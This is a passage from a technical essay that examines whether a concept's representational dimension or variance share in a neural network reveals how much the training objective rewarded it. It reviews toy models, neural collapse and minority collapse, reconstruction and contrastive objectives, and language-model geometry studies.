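This is the most favourable result for premise 3, because it concerns whole concepts and allows them more than one dimension. If the concepts share no directions, raising the weight on one of them never lowers its count. But the count rises in steps. Possibility still has one dimension when its weight rises from 0.12 to 1.7, then has two at 1.8. Above 16/9, further increases have no effect, because possibility has no more directions to add. An auditor can also draw conclusions about reward only if dimensions are scarce. If the layer had five dimensions instead of three, it would keep every direction at any positive weight, and the counts would show only how many directions each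 concept has.

The time spent training can have a similar effect even without a bottleneck. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a result by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli about linear networks with two layers that start from small, balanced weights. If s is the strength of a singular direction and a is how much of it the network has learned so far, then

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the timescale. The value of a stays near zero for a while, climbs quickly and levels off at s. Stronger directions climb earlier, so the network acquires them one at a time. If the loss gives a direction a weight of q, the right-hand side becomes 2qa(s − a), so a heavier weight also makes the network learn it sooner. An auditor who examined the network partway through training might find more dimensions for the more heavily weighted concept. With enough training, the network would learn every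 direction and the difference would disappear.

### From the optimum to trained networks

All these allocations are optima, and Shi and colleagues caution that Scherlis and colleagues' result doesn't show whether training reaches one. Equal rates of return are also only a local condition. They rule out improvements from small transfers of capacity, but a complete rearrangement could still lower the loss. For example, when kurtosis is below 3, two equally important features that split one dimension have equal rates of return, but the loss would be lower if either took the whole dimension.

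Elhage and colleagues encountered this difficulty even with five features in two dimensions. Training often missed the best arrangement because it had trouble moving between different shapes. To get clean results, they trained each model several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. An auditor usually has a single finished network and can't check whether its arrangement is the best one, because there is no list of its features.

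Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that researchers call "capacity", including the ratio of features to dimensions, the width a layer needs for a linear map to recover its features, and the number of new features a network can compute. The capacity Cᵢ describes only the geometry of the feature directions. It does not determine how accurately the network can recover a feature or whether later layers use it. In the example with two features and one dimension, each feature has a capacity of 1/2 however rare it is. The ReLU recovers 89 per cent of a feature's variance when the features are active 10 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent when they are active 1 per cent of the time. The best linear probe recovers 50 per cent in both cases. Features with the same capacity can therefore differ in how accurately the network recovers them, and a linear probe may miss the difference.

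The form of the loss also matters. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network with 50 neurons had to compute a simple function of each of 100 features. When trained on squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest, but when trained on higher powers of the error, it spread its mistakes almost evenly across all 100.

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, applied the capacity formula to ordinary networks. There is no standard way to do this because ordinary networks don't come with a list of features, so they used the columns of each layer's weight matrix instead. They trained four-layer networks to compute functions that depend on only a few of the inputs. Some networks were trained on correct labels and others on shuffled labels, from which a network can learn nothing that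 helps with new examples.

With 100 training examples, the networks trained on correct and shuffled labels had similar distributions of capacity, although their test losses were 6.3 and 9.5. With 20,000 examples, most capacities in the first layer of the network with correct labels were near zero and a few important features had more, much as the theory suggests. This pattern did not appear with shuffled labels, and it faded in deeper layers. Göring and colleagues report that in the final layer it was the network with shuffled labels that had mostly zero capacities and a few larger ones, while the network with correct labels had a diffuse spread. The test loss was 6.4 with shuffled labels and 0.0000002 with correct ones, so an auditor who looked for a few prominent features in the final layer would have picked the network that had learned nothing useful.

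These comparisons don't refute premise 3, because they measure performance on new examples and the premise is about value to the training objective. Memorising shuffled labels also lowers the training loss. Göring and colleagues found a more direct problem for the auditor. They could change the distribution of capacities considerably by adjusting γ, a number that divides the network's output during training. Changing γ leaves the examples and their labels the same, so two networks trained on the same task can divide their capacity differently.

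## What happens to dimension when the objective changes

The toy models describe how a network should divide its dimensions if training finds the best arrangement. To test premise 3 on ordinary trained networks, researchers have to change the objective while keeping the architecture and inputs the same, then measure how the representation changes. The objective includes the data used to compute the loss, so they can change it by relabeling the same images or giving some examples more weight, as well as by replacing the loss formula. Most such experiments measure the geometry of a whole layer rather than the dimension of a single concept, so they give the auditor only indirect evidence.

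### Neural collapse

The clearest results concern the last hidden layer of a classifier, where the network scores each class by multiplying the activations by that class's weight vector. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho found that the representations in this layer form a simple shape if training continues long after the network has classified every training example correctly. They called this neural collapse. The representations of each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean. Measured from the overall mean, the C class means have the same length, and the angle between any two has cosine −1/(C − 1), which is about 96 degrees for ten classes. Together, the means span C − 1 dimensions.

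Ten class means almost always span nine dimensions, even without training. Training moves nearly all of the layer's variance into those nine dimensions and divides it equally among them. With ten equally common classes, a fully collapsed layer has a participation ratio of exactly nine.

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, explain the shape with a simplified model that keeps only the last layer of weights. Each example's representation can be any vector, subject to a limit on average squared length. A similar limit on the weights stands in for weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The loss falls as an example's score for its own class rises above its scores for the others. Because length is limited, the loss is lowest when all representations in a class point in the same direction and the classes are spread as far apart as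 possible. Fang and colleagues prove that every optimum has this shape if the classes are equally common and the loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class.

Suppose two networks see the same images of ten kinds of object, five of them animals and five vehicles. One network has to name the kind, while the other only has to answer "animal" or "vehicle". If both collapse completely, their last hidden layers differ as follows.

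| Quantity | Trained on ten kinds | Trained on two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions spanned by the means of the ten kinds | 9 | 1 |
| Dimensions for animal against vehicle | 1 | 1 |
| Dimensions for differences within the groups | 8 | 0 |
| Variance share of animal against vehicle | 1/9 | 1 |

The share of 1/9 comes from the angles between the means. If each of the ten means has length one, the average of the five animal means has squared length (5 − 20/9)/25 = 1/9.

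The differences within the groups behave as premise 3 predicts, because they lose all eight dimensions once the objective stops rewarding them. But the number of dimensions is a poor measure of how much the objective rewarded them. In the first network, knowing the group lowers the loss by log 2, or 0.69, and then knowing the kind lowers it by another log 5, or 1.61. Knowing the kind is therefore worth 2.3 times as much as knowing the group, but it takes up eight times as many dimensions. A heavier penalty for confusing animals with vehicles also couldn't raise that concept's count above one. A concept's share of the variance does respond to how much the loss rewards it, but only relative to everything else the loss rewards. Knowing the group is worth 0.69 in both networks, yet its share rises from a ninth in the first to the whole in the second.

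Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, made a similar comparison with real networks. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on the merged labels. By the usual measures, the last hidden layer collapsed to five clusters, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes. These smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the training data. To test how well the network still separated the original classes, they split each of the five clusters in two without using labels and trained a linear probe on the ten resulting groups. The probe's predictions matched the original classes more than 93 per cent of the time, about as often as those of a network trained on all ten labels.

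Five labels account for only four dimensions, but ten distinct class means can still span nine. An auditor who counted directions without regard to their size could therefore attribute distinctions to the objective that it never rewarded and that came from the images. Yang and colleagues trained networks on the 20 official groupings of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Bicycles and motorcycles mixed together but stayed apart from buses and trains, although all four had the same label. These smaller clusters appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older design, so the type of network mattered too.

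The same study also contains strong evidence that labels shape the geometry. Yang and colleagues randomly split each CIFAR-10 class in two, giving 20 labels. The network first formed 10 clusters and later moved towards 20. Nothing in the photographs distinguishes the two halves of a class, so only the objective can explain the extra clusters.

### Minority collapse

Balanced training data give every class the same weight in the loss. Fang and colleagues studied the case where some classes have R times as many examples as others. Raising R lowers the value of telling the rare classes apart, because they contribute less to the average loss.

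Suppose that five classes are common, five are rare, and R is 1,000. About 0.1 per cent of the examples then belong to rare classes. If the network can identify an example as rare but can't distinguish between the five rare classes, its loss on that example is log 5, or 1.61. This adds only 0.0016 to the average loss over all the data. To remove it, the network would have to point the five rare classes' weight vectors in different directions, which uses up length that could lower the loss on the common classes.

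Fang and colleagues solved their model numerically and found a threshold value of R. Below it, the angles between the rare classes' weight vectors narrow as R increases. Above it, the vectors are identical, so the network gives every rare class the same probability whatever the input. They call this minority collapse, and they proved it only for the limit in which R grows without bound. They then trained VGG and ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and the rare classes merged there too. For VGG on CIFAR-10, the threshold was close to the one their model predicted.

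Fang and colleagues report the angles between weight vectors, which determine the number of dimensions in their model. The ten vectors add up to zero, because a component shared by all of them would raise every score equally and so add length without helping to separate the classes. With three common and seven rare classes, the vectors span nine dimensions before the rare ones merge. Merging leaves four distinct vectors, which span three dimensions. The angles between the rare vectors narrow all the way to the threshold where they merge, but the number of dimensions stays at nine until then, so it doesn't show that the merger is approaching.

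Fang and colleagues could also reverse the effect by duplicating the rare examples, which adds no new pictures but multiplies the weight of the existing ones in the loss. In the model, duplicating each rare example R times restores equal angles between all the classes. In the trained networks, the angles between the rare classes widened as the weight increased. With R at 1,000 and five rare classes of clothing, the best weight they tried raised VGG's accuracy on those classes from 20.3 to 57.2 per cent. The largest weight, 1,000, never gave the best accuracy, so more equal angles did not guarantee better performance on new pictures.

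This is close to the experiment that premise 3 calls for, because Fang and colleagues changed how much the loss rewarded certain distinctions and the geometry changed as a result. It is also the clearest case in which geometry shows that training neglected some distinctions. An auditor who finds that several weight vectors coincide knows that the network cannot distinguish those classes, and can compare the result with the equal angles that theory predicts for balanced training. But the method needs a list of classes with one weight vector each, so it does not apply to a concept such as heading in the middle of a video network, which has no such vector and no known angle for comparison.

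### Reconstruction, prediction and contrast

Objectives that use no labels also favour some concepts over others. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of activations and rebuilds the image from them, and its loss is the squared error over all the pixels. If both steps are linear, the best list of K activations records the image's position along the K directions in which the pixels vary most. A concept then gets dimensions according to how much pixel variance it accounts for.

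Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, analyse a linear network that has to reconstruct images and predict labels from the same activations, with a weight of λ on the reconstruction error. To illustrate their result, suppose the images vary independently in brightness, with a variance of 100, and in shape, with a variance of 1. The label is the shape, and the layer has a single activation. If it encodes brightness, the network can't reconstruct the shape or predict the label, and the loss is 1 + λ. If it encodes shape, the network predicts the label but can't reconstruct the brightness, and the loss is 100λ. The best choice is therefore shape when λ is below 1/99 and brightness when it is above, so changing λ can change which concept the network encodes even when the images and architecture stay the same.

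A similar conflict appears with photographs. Balestriero and LeCun trained classifiers on filtered images from TinyImageNet, a collection with many classes. A classifier reached 45 per cent accuracy using the high-variance directions that account for 90 per cent of the pixel variance, but 55 per cent using low-variance directions that account for only 20 per cent. The conflict largely disappeared for pictures without backgrounds. Hiding parts of the image, as VideoMAE-v2's training does, can reduce the conflict, although the best patch size differs between collections. Adding Gaussian noise provably makes no difference in the linear case.

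In another experiment, Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders that were identical except that one of each pair also had a classification loss. The two reconstructed images equally well, but for a given reconstruction error, the accuracy of a classifier using the representation ranged from 50 to almost 90 per cent. The added loss thus changed how well the class could be read from the representation without affecting reconstruction. They measured accuracy, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the class took up more dimensions or was represented more clearly in the same number.

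Contrastive objectives compare representations rather than pixels. The network receives two altered copies of each image, perhaps with different crops or colours, and the loss pulls their representations together while pushing those of different images apart. Predictive objectives such as V-JEPA's also compare representations, specifically a predicted one with the actual one. Both kinds of training need some safeguard against mapping every image to the same point, because the copies would then match and the predictions would be correct without the network learning anything.

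In a partial version of this failure, called dimensional collapse, the representations stay spread out but occupy fewer dimensions than the layer has. A contrastive loss could cause this. If the copies of an image differ strongly in colour, any direction that carries colour moves them apart and raises the loss. Training will shrink that direction unless colour helps enough in telling different images apart. An autoencoder would probably keep it, because colour accounts for much of the variance in pixels. If contrastive training did remove the direction, that would agree with premise 3, because representing colour raises the contrastive loss more than it lowers it.

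Supervised contrastive training is an extreme case because it pulls together the representations of all images with the same label, so any variation within a class raises the loss. Fang and colleagues prove that, for C classes, the optimum in their model has C − 1 dimensions, the same number as with cross-entropy.

None of this measures how many dimensions a named concept gains or loses when the objective changes from reconstruction to prediction. The erasure counts for V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE networks can't show this either, because the networks and probing methods differed along with the objective.

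### Language models before and after fine-tuning

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed the OLMo-2 and Pythia language models as they learned to predict the next token. They calculated the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy described earlier, from the last layer's representations of thousands of passages. While the loss fell almost steadily, the effective rank dropped, then grew two- or threefold, and then fell again. The objective stayed the same, so the dimension of the whole representation depends on when training stops.

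To find the cause, Li and colleagues trained a small linear model with more classes than dimensions and some classes more common than others. With cross-entropy, the effective rank rose and later fell. With squared error, it rose and levelled off, so changing only the loss removed the late fall in dimension. But effective rank was measured over the whole layer, and making the classes equally common also removed the fall.

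Developers usually train a language model further after this first stage. Li and colleagues measured how the effective rank changed during this further training in Tülu 3.1, a model based on Llama-3.1-8B. It rose during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and again during direct preference optimisation, which makes the answers people preferred more likely than the ones they rejected. It fell in the last stage, when reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could verify. The preference loss has the same form as a contrastive loss with a single rejected example, which may help explain the rise during preference optimisation. However, each stage used different data and started from the model the previous stage had produced, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

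The model's answers became less varied as the dimension fell during reinforcement learning. After 2,400 steps, the model did better than before on problems from a mathematics competition when it had 16 attempts at each, but worse when it had 256. Li and colleagues describe such links as correlations.

They also found that the directions with the most variance can matter little to a task. When they kept only the top ten, OLMo-2 7B's accuracy on four-option science questions fell from 97.0 to 15.5 per cent. When they deleted only those ten, accuracy was 96.6 per cent. A concept with a large share of the variance may therefore contribute little to a model's performance on a particular test.

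The rise and fall of dimension estimates across layers, described earlier, is less informative about the objective. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, found this pattern in most of 28 models, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar early rise in effective rank in eight others. These models learned from different data, so the common shape can't be used to infer what training on any one dataset rewarded.

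Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, came closer to isolating the effect of data. They took RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, and trained it further on 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about tasks such as booking. They kept the architecture and the loss formula the same. Before and after this training, they applied TwoNN to the 128 nearest neighbours of each of 60,000 token representations and averaged the results.

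The estimates fell by 1.19 standard deviations on MultiWOZ conversations that the model had not trained on, compared with shifts of 0.08 on Reddit comments and 0.1 on Wikipedia. A simple reading of premise 3 would predict a rise on MultiWOZ, since the new objective put all its weight on such conversations. The result doesn't refute the premise, because a collection of conversations isn't a concept, and training may have removed variation that was useless for filling in the words. TwoNN also has the faults described earlier, and Ruppik and colleagues recommend interpreting only relative changes. Even so, an auditor who took low dimension as a sign of neglect would have picked out the kind of text the model had just trained on.

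*Less is More* also connects falling dimension with successful learning in other experiments. In one, small networks were trained to add numbers modulo 197. Those trained on 10 or 15 per cent of all the sums memorised them but failed on new ones, and their estimated dimension rose and stayed high. Those trained on larger fractions eventually solved new sums, and their dimension began to fall at about the time they started to do so. In another experiment, the language model BERT learned to recognise emotions in conversations. The estimate fell from about 9.94 to 7.25 in the first pass through the data, then rose to about 8 as the model overfitted, doing better on the training examples while its loss on new ones increased. The objective rewarded the overfitting as well as the earlier learning, even though they moved the dimension in opposite directions.

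### From objective to geometry and back

There is good evidence that a classifier's objective shapes its geometry. Changing the labels creates or removes clusters in the last hidden layer, and the weight of a class in the loss affects how far the network places it from other classes. None of these studies varied how much a single concept mattered to the objective and counted its dimensions in the middle layers.

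An auditor can infer a network's objective from its geometry only if different objectives produce different geometries. Zhou, You and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Losses Created Equal*, tested this for four losses: cross-entropy, squared error, focal loss and label smoothing. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies well. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class from 100 per cent and spreads the difference across the classes. With ten classes and a common setting, the targets are 91 per cent for the correct class and 1 per cent for each of the others. Zhou and colleagues proved that label smoothing and focal loss have neural collapse as their only optimum in a model much like that of Fang and colleagues, as others had already shown for cross-entropy and squared error. In their experiments, large networks that trained for long enough had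 essentially the same representations of the training data under all four losses, apart from a rotation, so an auditor could not tell from the final geometry which loss had produced it.

A defender of the inference can reply that the auditor wants to recover the objective's values, not its formula, and that all four losses arguably place the same value on every distinction because they treat every class alike. The reply is fair, but objectives with different values can also leave the same number of dimensions. In the linear bottleneck, a concept keeps the same number of dimensions over a wide range of weights. In minority collapse, the weight vectors span nine dimensions at every imbalance below the threshold.

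If the weight vectors of three classes coincide, those classes may have been rare, or the developers may have given them little weight in the loss. Fang and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay made the vectors merge at a lower class imbalance, so we can't tell from the merging alone how little the loss rewarded the distinction.

The four losses are not equivalent in every setting, and the differences might help an auditor. *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features* (2022) identifies settings in which the optimum for label smoothing is not neural collapse. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) reports that networks approach neural collapse faster with label smoothing than with plain cross-entropy, so the two losses may produce different geometries if training stops early. Zhou and colleagues also expect different losses to give different results when the network is too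 small or the training too short. But to use these differences, the auditor would need to know how far training had gone and what each loss would have produced by then.

Dimension can also vary when the objective stays the same. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, optimisers, weight decay and random seeds. All of them exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on the training images, but the effective dimension of their class representations differed. Within each of five architectures, networks with lower dimension tended to be less useful for classifying the new categories in CIFAR-100, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.95. An auditor comparing two of these networks could therefore find a real difference in dimension, linked to performance, and wrongly attribute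 it to the classification task, which was the same for both.

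## What changes a concept's share when the objective does not

Premise 4 requires influences other than the objective to be small or correctable. One can test this by training a network on two features that count equally in the loss and checking whether they take up equal shares of the representation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, did this with several kinds of network. They gave each feature its own output, made the features statistically independent, and in most experiments trained until the network computed every feature almost perfectly on new inputs. The features still took up very unequal shares of the representation.

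### Variance share

To find each feature's variance share, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the activations from the feature's value, the reverse of a probe. If φ(x) is the representation of an input x, φ̂(x) is the regression's prediction and φ̄ is the mean representation, the variance share is

share = 1 − E‖φ(x) − φ̂(x)‖² / E‖φ(x) − φ̄‖²,

where E is an average over test inputs. For a feature that is either present or absent, the prediction is the average representation of the inputs with it or of those without it. If these two averages are a distance D apart and a proportion p of inputs have the feature, it accounts for a variance of p(1 − p)D².

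Suppose half of all inputs have feature A and, independently, half have feature B. The average representations with and without the feature are 6 apart for A and 2 apart for B, and everything else adds a variance of 8. A accounts for a variance of 9 and B for 1, out of a total of 18, so their shares are 50 and about 6 per cent. But each feature has only one dimension. Moving B's averages from 2 to 4 apart would raise its share to 19 per cent without adding a dimension. Variance share measures the size of a feature's variation, so a result about it needs a separate test before it can be applied to a count of dimensions.

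### Easy and hard features

In the main experiment, a small network was trained to compute two features of a list of zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1 (their parity). Each feature was present half the time, so computing either one lowers its part of the loss from log 2 (about 0.69) to nearly zero.

*Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5 per cent. The objective rewarded both features equally, but an auditor who used variance share to measure reward would conclude that it rewarded the easy one ten times as much.

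The hard feature controlled the network's output as fully as the easy one did, despite its small share of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average representations with and without the hard feature, and added or subtracted multiples of it in the last hidden layer. This reversed the network's answer about the hard feature for every test input, and left its answers about the easy feature unchanged unless the shift was extremely large. The same method worked for the easy feature but required a larger shift.

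Part of the gap came from learning order, since networks learn the easy feature first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Another part came from the number of ways to compute parity. Four inputs can form 16 patterns, which a network can group in different ways before it reaches the answer. To capture these intermediate steps, the researchers repeated the regression with all 16 patterns as predictors. A large gap remained with this change alone, but it disappeared in networks that had also learned the hard feature first.

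The average representations of the 16 patterns can span up to 15 dimensions, while the easy feature needs only one. In the follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues say that nonlinear features like parity tend to spread their variance over more dimensions. A hard feature could therefore have a smaller share than an easy one but more dimensions, and an auditor's ranking would depend on whether they measured share or dimensions. Neither study counted dimensions, though these networks would suit such a test well because the value of each feature is known. The erasure count might well respond to the difference in size, since Jin and colleagues found that stretching the activations changes what survives deletion, but nobody has shown which feature would have the higher count.

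A feature's share also depends on what else the network learns. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on four features at once, adding easy features lowered the shares of the others, while adding hard ones raised the shares of simpler features. An auditor might find a small share for some concept only because the network also had to learn many easy ones.

### Frequency and the number of values

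Two other influences in these experiments are less clearly separate from reward. One is how common a feature is. In one experiment, the network learned two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in 50 per cent of the examples and the other in 10 per cent. The rarer features had smaller shares, although the network computed all four perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features in effect receive more updates, so the network learns them earlier.

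Some of this difference is arithmetic. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones, so a rare feature's variance would be 2.8 times smaller even if its averages were equally far apart. The rare features are also worth less to the objective. A network that knows only how often a feature occurs has a loss of 0.69 on a common feature and 0.33 on a rare one, so it has about half as much to gain from learning the rare one. The smaller share therefore agrees with premise 3, though it doesn't show that reward caused the difference. (In the toy models, too, a feature's frequency changed how much room it received.)

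Having more possible values can also increase a concept's share. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to answer questions about simple English sentences. Near the output, a noun's identity had a much larger share than whether it was singular or plural. Whether a sentence was positive, neutral or negative had a larger share than whether it was in the past or present tense.

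If a concept's k values are equally common, learning it lowers the loss by log k, which is 2.30 nats for ten values and 0.69 for two. The concept with the larger share of dimensions again lowers the loss more. But the k − 1 limit on dimensions would exaggerate the difference, because it allows the ten-value concept nine times as many dimensions for a loss reduction only 3.3 times as large.

### Position, architecture and training method

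A feature's share can change even when its value to the objective does not. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to read a string of letters and report eight of its features one after another, shuffling the order for each network. In the layer just before the output, features reported earlier generally had larger shares. An auditor could look up the order of a network's outputs, but other influences are harder to correct for because the direction of their effect changes.

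In one image experiment, each object had one of ten colours, ten textures and ten shapes, and the networks had to identify all three. Colour had the largest share of the last pooling layer in plain convolutional networks, while shape had the largest share in ResNets, which add connections that skip layers. Both kinds of network learned colour most easily and shape most slowly, so ease of learning does not explain the difference.

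When the researchers put three objects in each picture and reduced the labels to two values, both kinds of network favoured colour and texture over shape. The differences nearly disappeared one layer later. So an auditor would need to know how architecture, task and layer combine, and nobody has a general rule for this.

The training method can also reverse which feature gets the larger share. Dropout is a common technique that switches off randomly chosen activations during training. Without it, the small network gave the easy feature a larger share under every optimiser (the rule for updating the parameters) that Lampinen and colleagues tried. With moderate dropout, this was still true for SGD and AdaGrad, but under most of the other optimisers, including the widely used Adam, the hard feature got a slightly larger share.

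That reversal appeared only at the very end of training. Before then, the easy feature dominated even when the network was already more than 90 per cent accurate on the hard one. Dropout also had little effect on which features dominated in transformers trained on letter strings. Lampinen and colleagues therefore expect large models, which developers rarely train to full convergence, to behave more like the small networks did earlier in training. This is a reasonable guess, but their experiments used small networks and artificial data.

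### Evidence from language models

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, applied these ideas to small language models. They trained the models on facts about invented people, such as where someone was born, written in two artificial languages. All the models could recall a fact in the language they had learned it in, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 per cent. This accuracy was high when a model represented the same fact similarly in both languages, and low when it represented the languages separately.

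Blum and colleagues found two causes of this separation. One was how much the language helped to predict the answer. If one language mentions Madrid more often, for example, recognising that language lowers the loss before the model has learned the individual facts. They added examples that made the mix of answers more or less alike in the two languages, and transfer was worst when the mixes differed most, which supports premise 3. The other cause was how easily the model could recognise the language, which they varied by splitting the text into letters instead of whole words. This leaves the facts unchanged, so it is the kind of influence premise 4 has to exclude. An auditor who found language strongly represented in one of these models could not tell whether it had been useful or merely easy to detect. Blum and colleagues measured the similarity of representations, so their results support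 the general idea but do not replicate the variance shares.

In larger language models, variance can be a poor guide to what the model uses. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) studied six models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, all of which predict the next token. The participation ratio of the last layer, which measures how widely variance spreads across dimensions, was 1.4 in the smaller GPT-2 model and 113 in Pythia-70m. But every model needed between 71 and 88 per cent of the layer's dimensions to predict text nearly as well as it did with all of them. The spread of variance can therefore differ about eightyfold between models that have the same kind of objective and need a similar share of their dimensions. The models differed in both training data and architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause.

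In GPT-2, two directions carried 90 per cent of the variance in the last layer. A concept represented entirely outside those two directions could have a share of at most 10 per cent, however much the model relied on it. Quemy added small pushes of equal size to the representation along various directions and measured the change in the predicted probabilities by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Pushes along the eight directions of greatest variance produced a change of 0.12 on average. Pushes along random directions produced a change of 0.56, and pushes along the eight directions to which the output was most sensitive produced a change of 6.0.

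Quemy also found that frequency can affect dimension and variance share in opposite directions. For each token, he measured the smallest number of dimensions needed to keep the prediction almost intact. The median was 8 for the most frequent quarter of tokens and more than 128 for the rarest quarter. In the small networks of Lampinen and colleagues, by contrast, rarer features had smaller variance shares. The two results don't conflict, because a token to be predicted isn't the same as a feature with its own output. But an auditor can't assume that a frequency correction for one measure will suit another.

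### Complexity of the input

Estimates of intrinsic dimension can also rise when the input becomes more complex. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* uses the TwoNN estimator to compare matched sets of sentences in six language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One set joined four short clauses with "and", as in "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting". The other replaced "and" with "that", nesting each clause inside the one before. The nested sentences had higher estimates in all six models, and in most of them the difference began at or before the middle layers.

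The other contrasts gave weaker results. Sentences with a clause in the middle, such as "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting", had higher estimates in earlier layers than sentences with the clause at the end. The difference vanished in later layers, and in four of the models it reversed. Sentences with an ambiguous clause had slightly higher estimates than unambiguous ones.

Longer inputs also gave higher estimates, as expected, since they leave more room for variation. The highest estimate in each model was largest for 100-word passages, smaller for the 18-word sentences with four clauses, and smallest for sentences of about 8 to 13 words. TwoNN is unreliable as a measure of true dimension, but its known errors probably don't explain the whole difference between the sentences joined by "and" and those joined by "that", because the two sets were so closely matched.

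These comparisons support the view that dimension reflects a concept's complexity rather than how much the objective rewards it. Each pair of estimates came from the same trained model, and nobody had changed the objective to reward nesting more. An auditor who found a higher dimension for nested sentences could not conclude that training had emphasised nesting, because the difference could simply reflect the extra structure in those sentences.

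All six models had higher loss on the more complex sentences, so there was more loss left to remove. A defender of premise 3 could therefore answer that complexity and reward go together. But a high remaining loss doesn't show that training has rewarded a concept so far, or even that representing it better would reduce the loss, since some text is unpredictable. Unusual constructions also contribute little to the average loss.

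Other measurements give this answer mixed support. Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, estimated the local dimension around each of many short texts. In the middle layers, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.37, 0.49 and 0.16 with three language models' prediction error on the texts. Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, treated the tokens of a single text as the set of points. Dimension and prediction error were almost uncorrelated once they controlled for text length. The estimated dimension was about 8 for scientific prose and about 10.5 for creative or opinion writing, while measures of syntax mattered little. The different sets of points may explain why syntax had a clearer effect in the matched sentences.

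For images, the data seem to have a strong influence. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, trained six convolutional architectures on 11 collections of images, including photographs, handwritten digits and medical scans. Every network had to sort images into two equally common classes, so going from guessing to perfect classification would lower the loss by log 2 each time. Yet the highest dimension estimate across a network's layers averaged 6 for prostate scans and 39 for ImageNet photographs. Across the 11 collections, this peak correlated at 0.89 with the estimated dimension of the images themselves.

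The peak was about twice the dimension of the images. Schulte and Rügamer's theorem rules out such a rise in the true dimension, so the estimates must partly reflect something else. The collections also differed in how hard the classes were to tell apart, and Konz and Mazurowski say that separating this influence from that of image dimension will take experiments that control image dimension. Until then, the correlation is a good reason not to compare networks trained on different data, but an auditor can't use it to work out how much to subtract.

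### Whether an auditor can correct for these influences

The natural way to defend premise 4 is to measure the other influences, fit a regression that predicts dimension from them, and treat what is left over as a sign of reward. Domenichelli and colleagues did the first part of this. For each text, they recorded 43 linguistic properties, such as its length and the proportion of nouns, and three measures of word frequency. Together these predicted 44 to 55 per cent of the variation in dimension in the middle layers of the three models, and less in early and late layers. Removing word frequency barely changed these percentages.

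The remaining half also contains estimation error and everything about the texts that the 46 measures leave out, such as topic, so it isn't a measure of reward. Domenichelli and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven copies of one model, Apertus, saved at different points in its training. The measures predicted dimension in the middle layer about equally well each time, and the proportion of common nouns was always the best single predictor. The link between text and dimension was therefore largely in place when the earliest copy was saved, after 210 billion tokens of training.

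Regression can also remove the effect the auditor wants to find. Frequency affects how much a concept contributes to the average loss, so correcting for frequency also removes part of the concept's value. Correcting for learning order has the same problem. In the linear network described earlier, giving a direction more weight in the loss made the network learn it sooner, so after this correction a heavily rewarded concept would look no different from the rest.

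The regression would also need data that an auditor may not have for a natural concept such as heading or physical possibility.

| Influence | What the auditor needs | Can the auditor know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values | The labels | Yes, but the auditor decides how finely to divide a heading |
| Length of the inputs | The test inputs | Yes |
| Frequency | The training data, labelled for the concept | Only with the developer's help and much labelling |
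| Learning order | Copies of the network saved during training | Only if the developer kept them |
| Architecture, optimiser and dropout | The developer's records | Yes, but not the direction of their effect |
| Complexity | The steps needed to compute the concept from the input | Not at present, except by rough proxies |
| Other features the network computes | A full list of them | No |

Without the training data, an auditor can estimate some frequencies from the model, but only roughly. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* attempts this for facts that link a subject to an object, such as a country to its capital.

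This 2025 paper's estimates of how often the object appeared in the training data were typically off by a factor of about eight. Its estimates of how often the subject and object appeared together were not clearly better than guessing the average.

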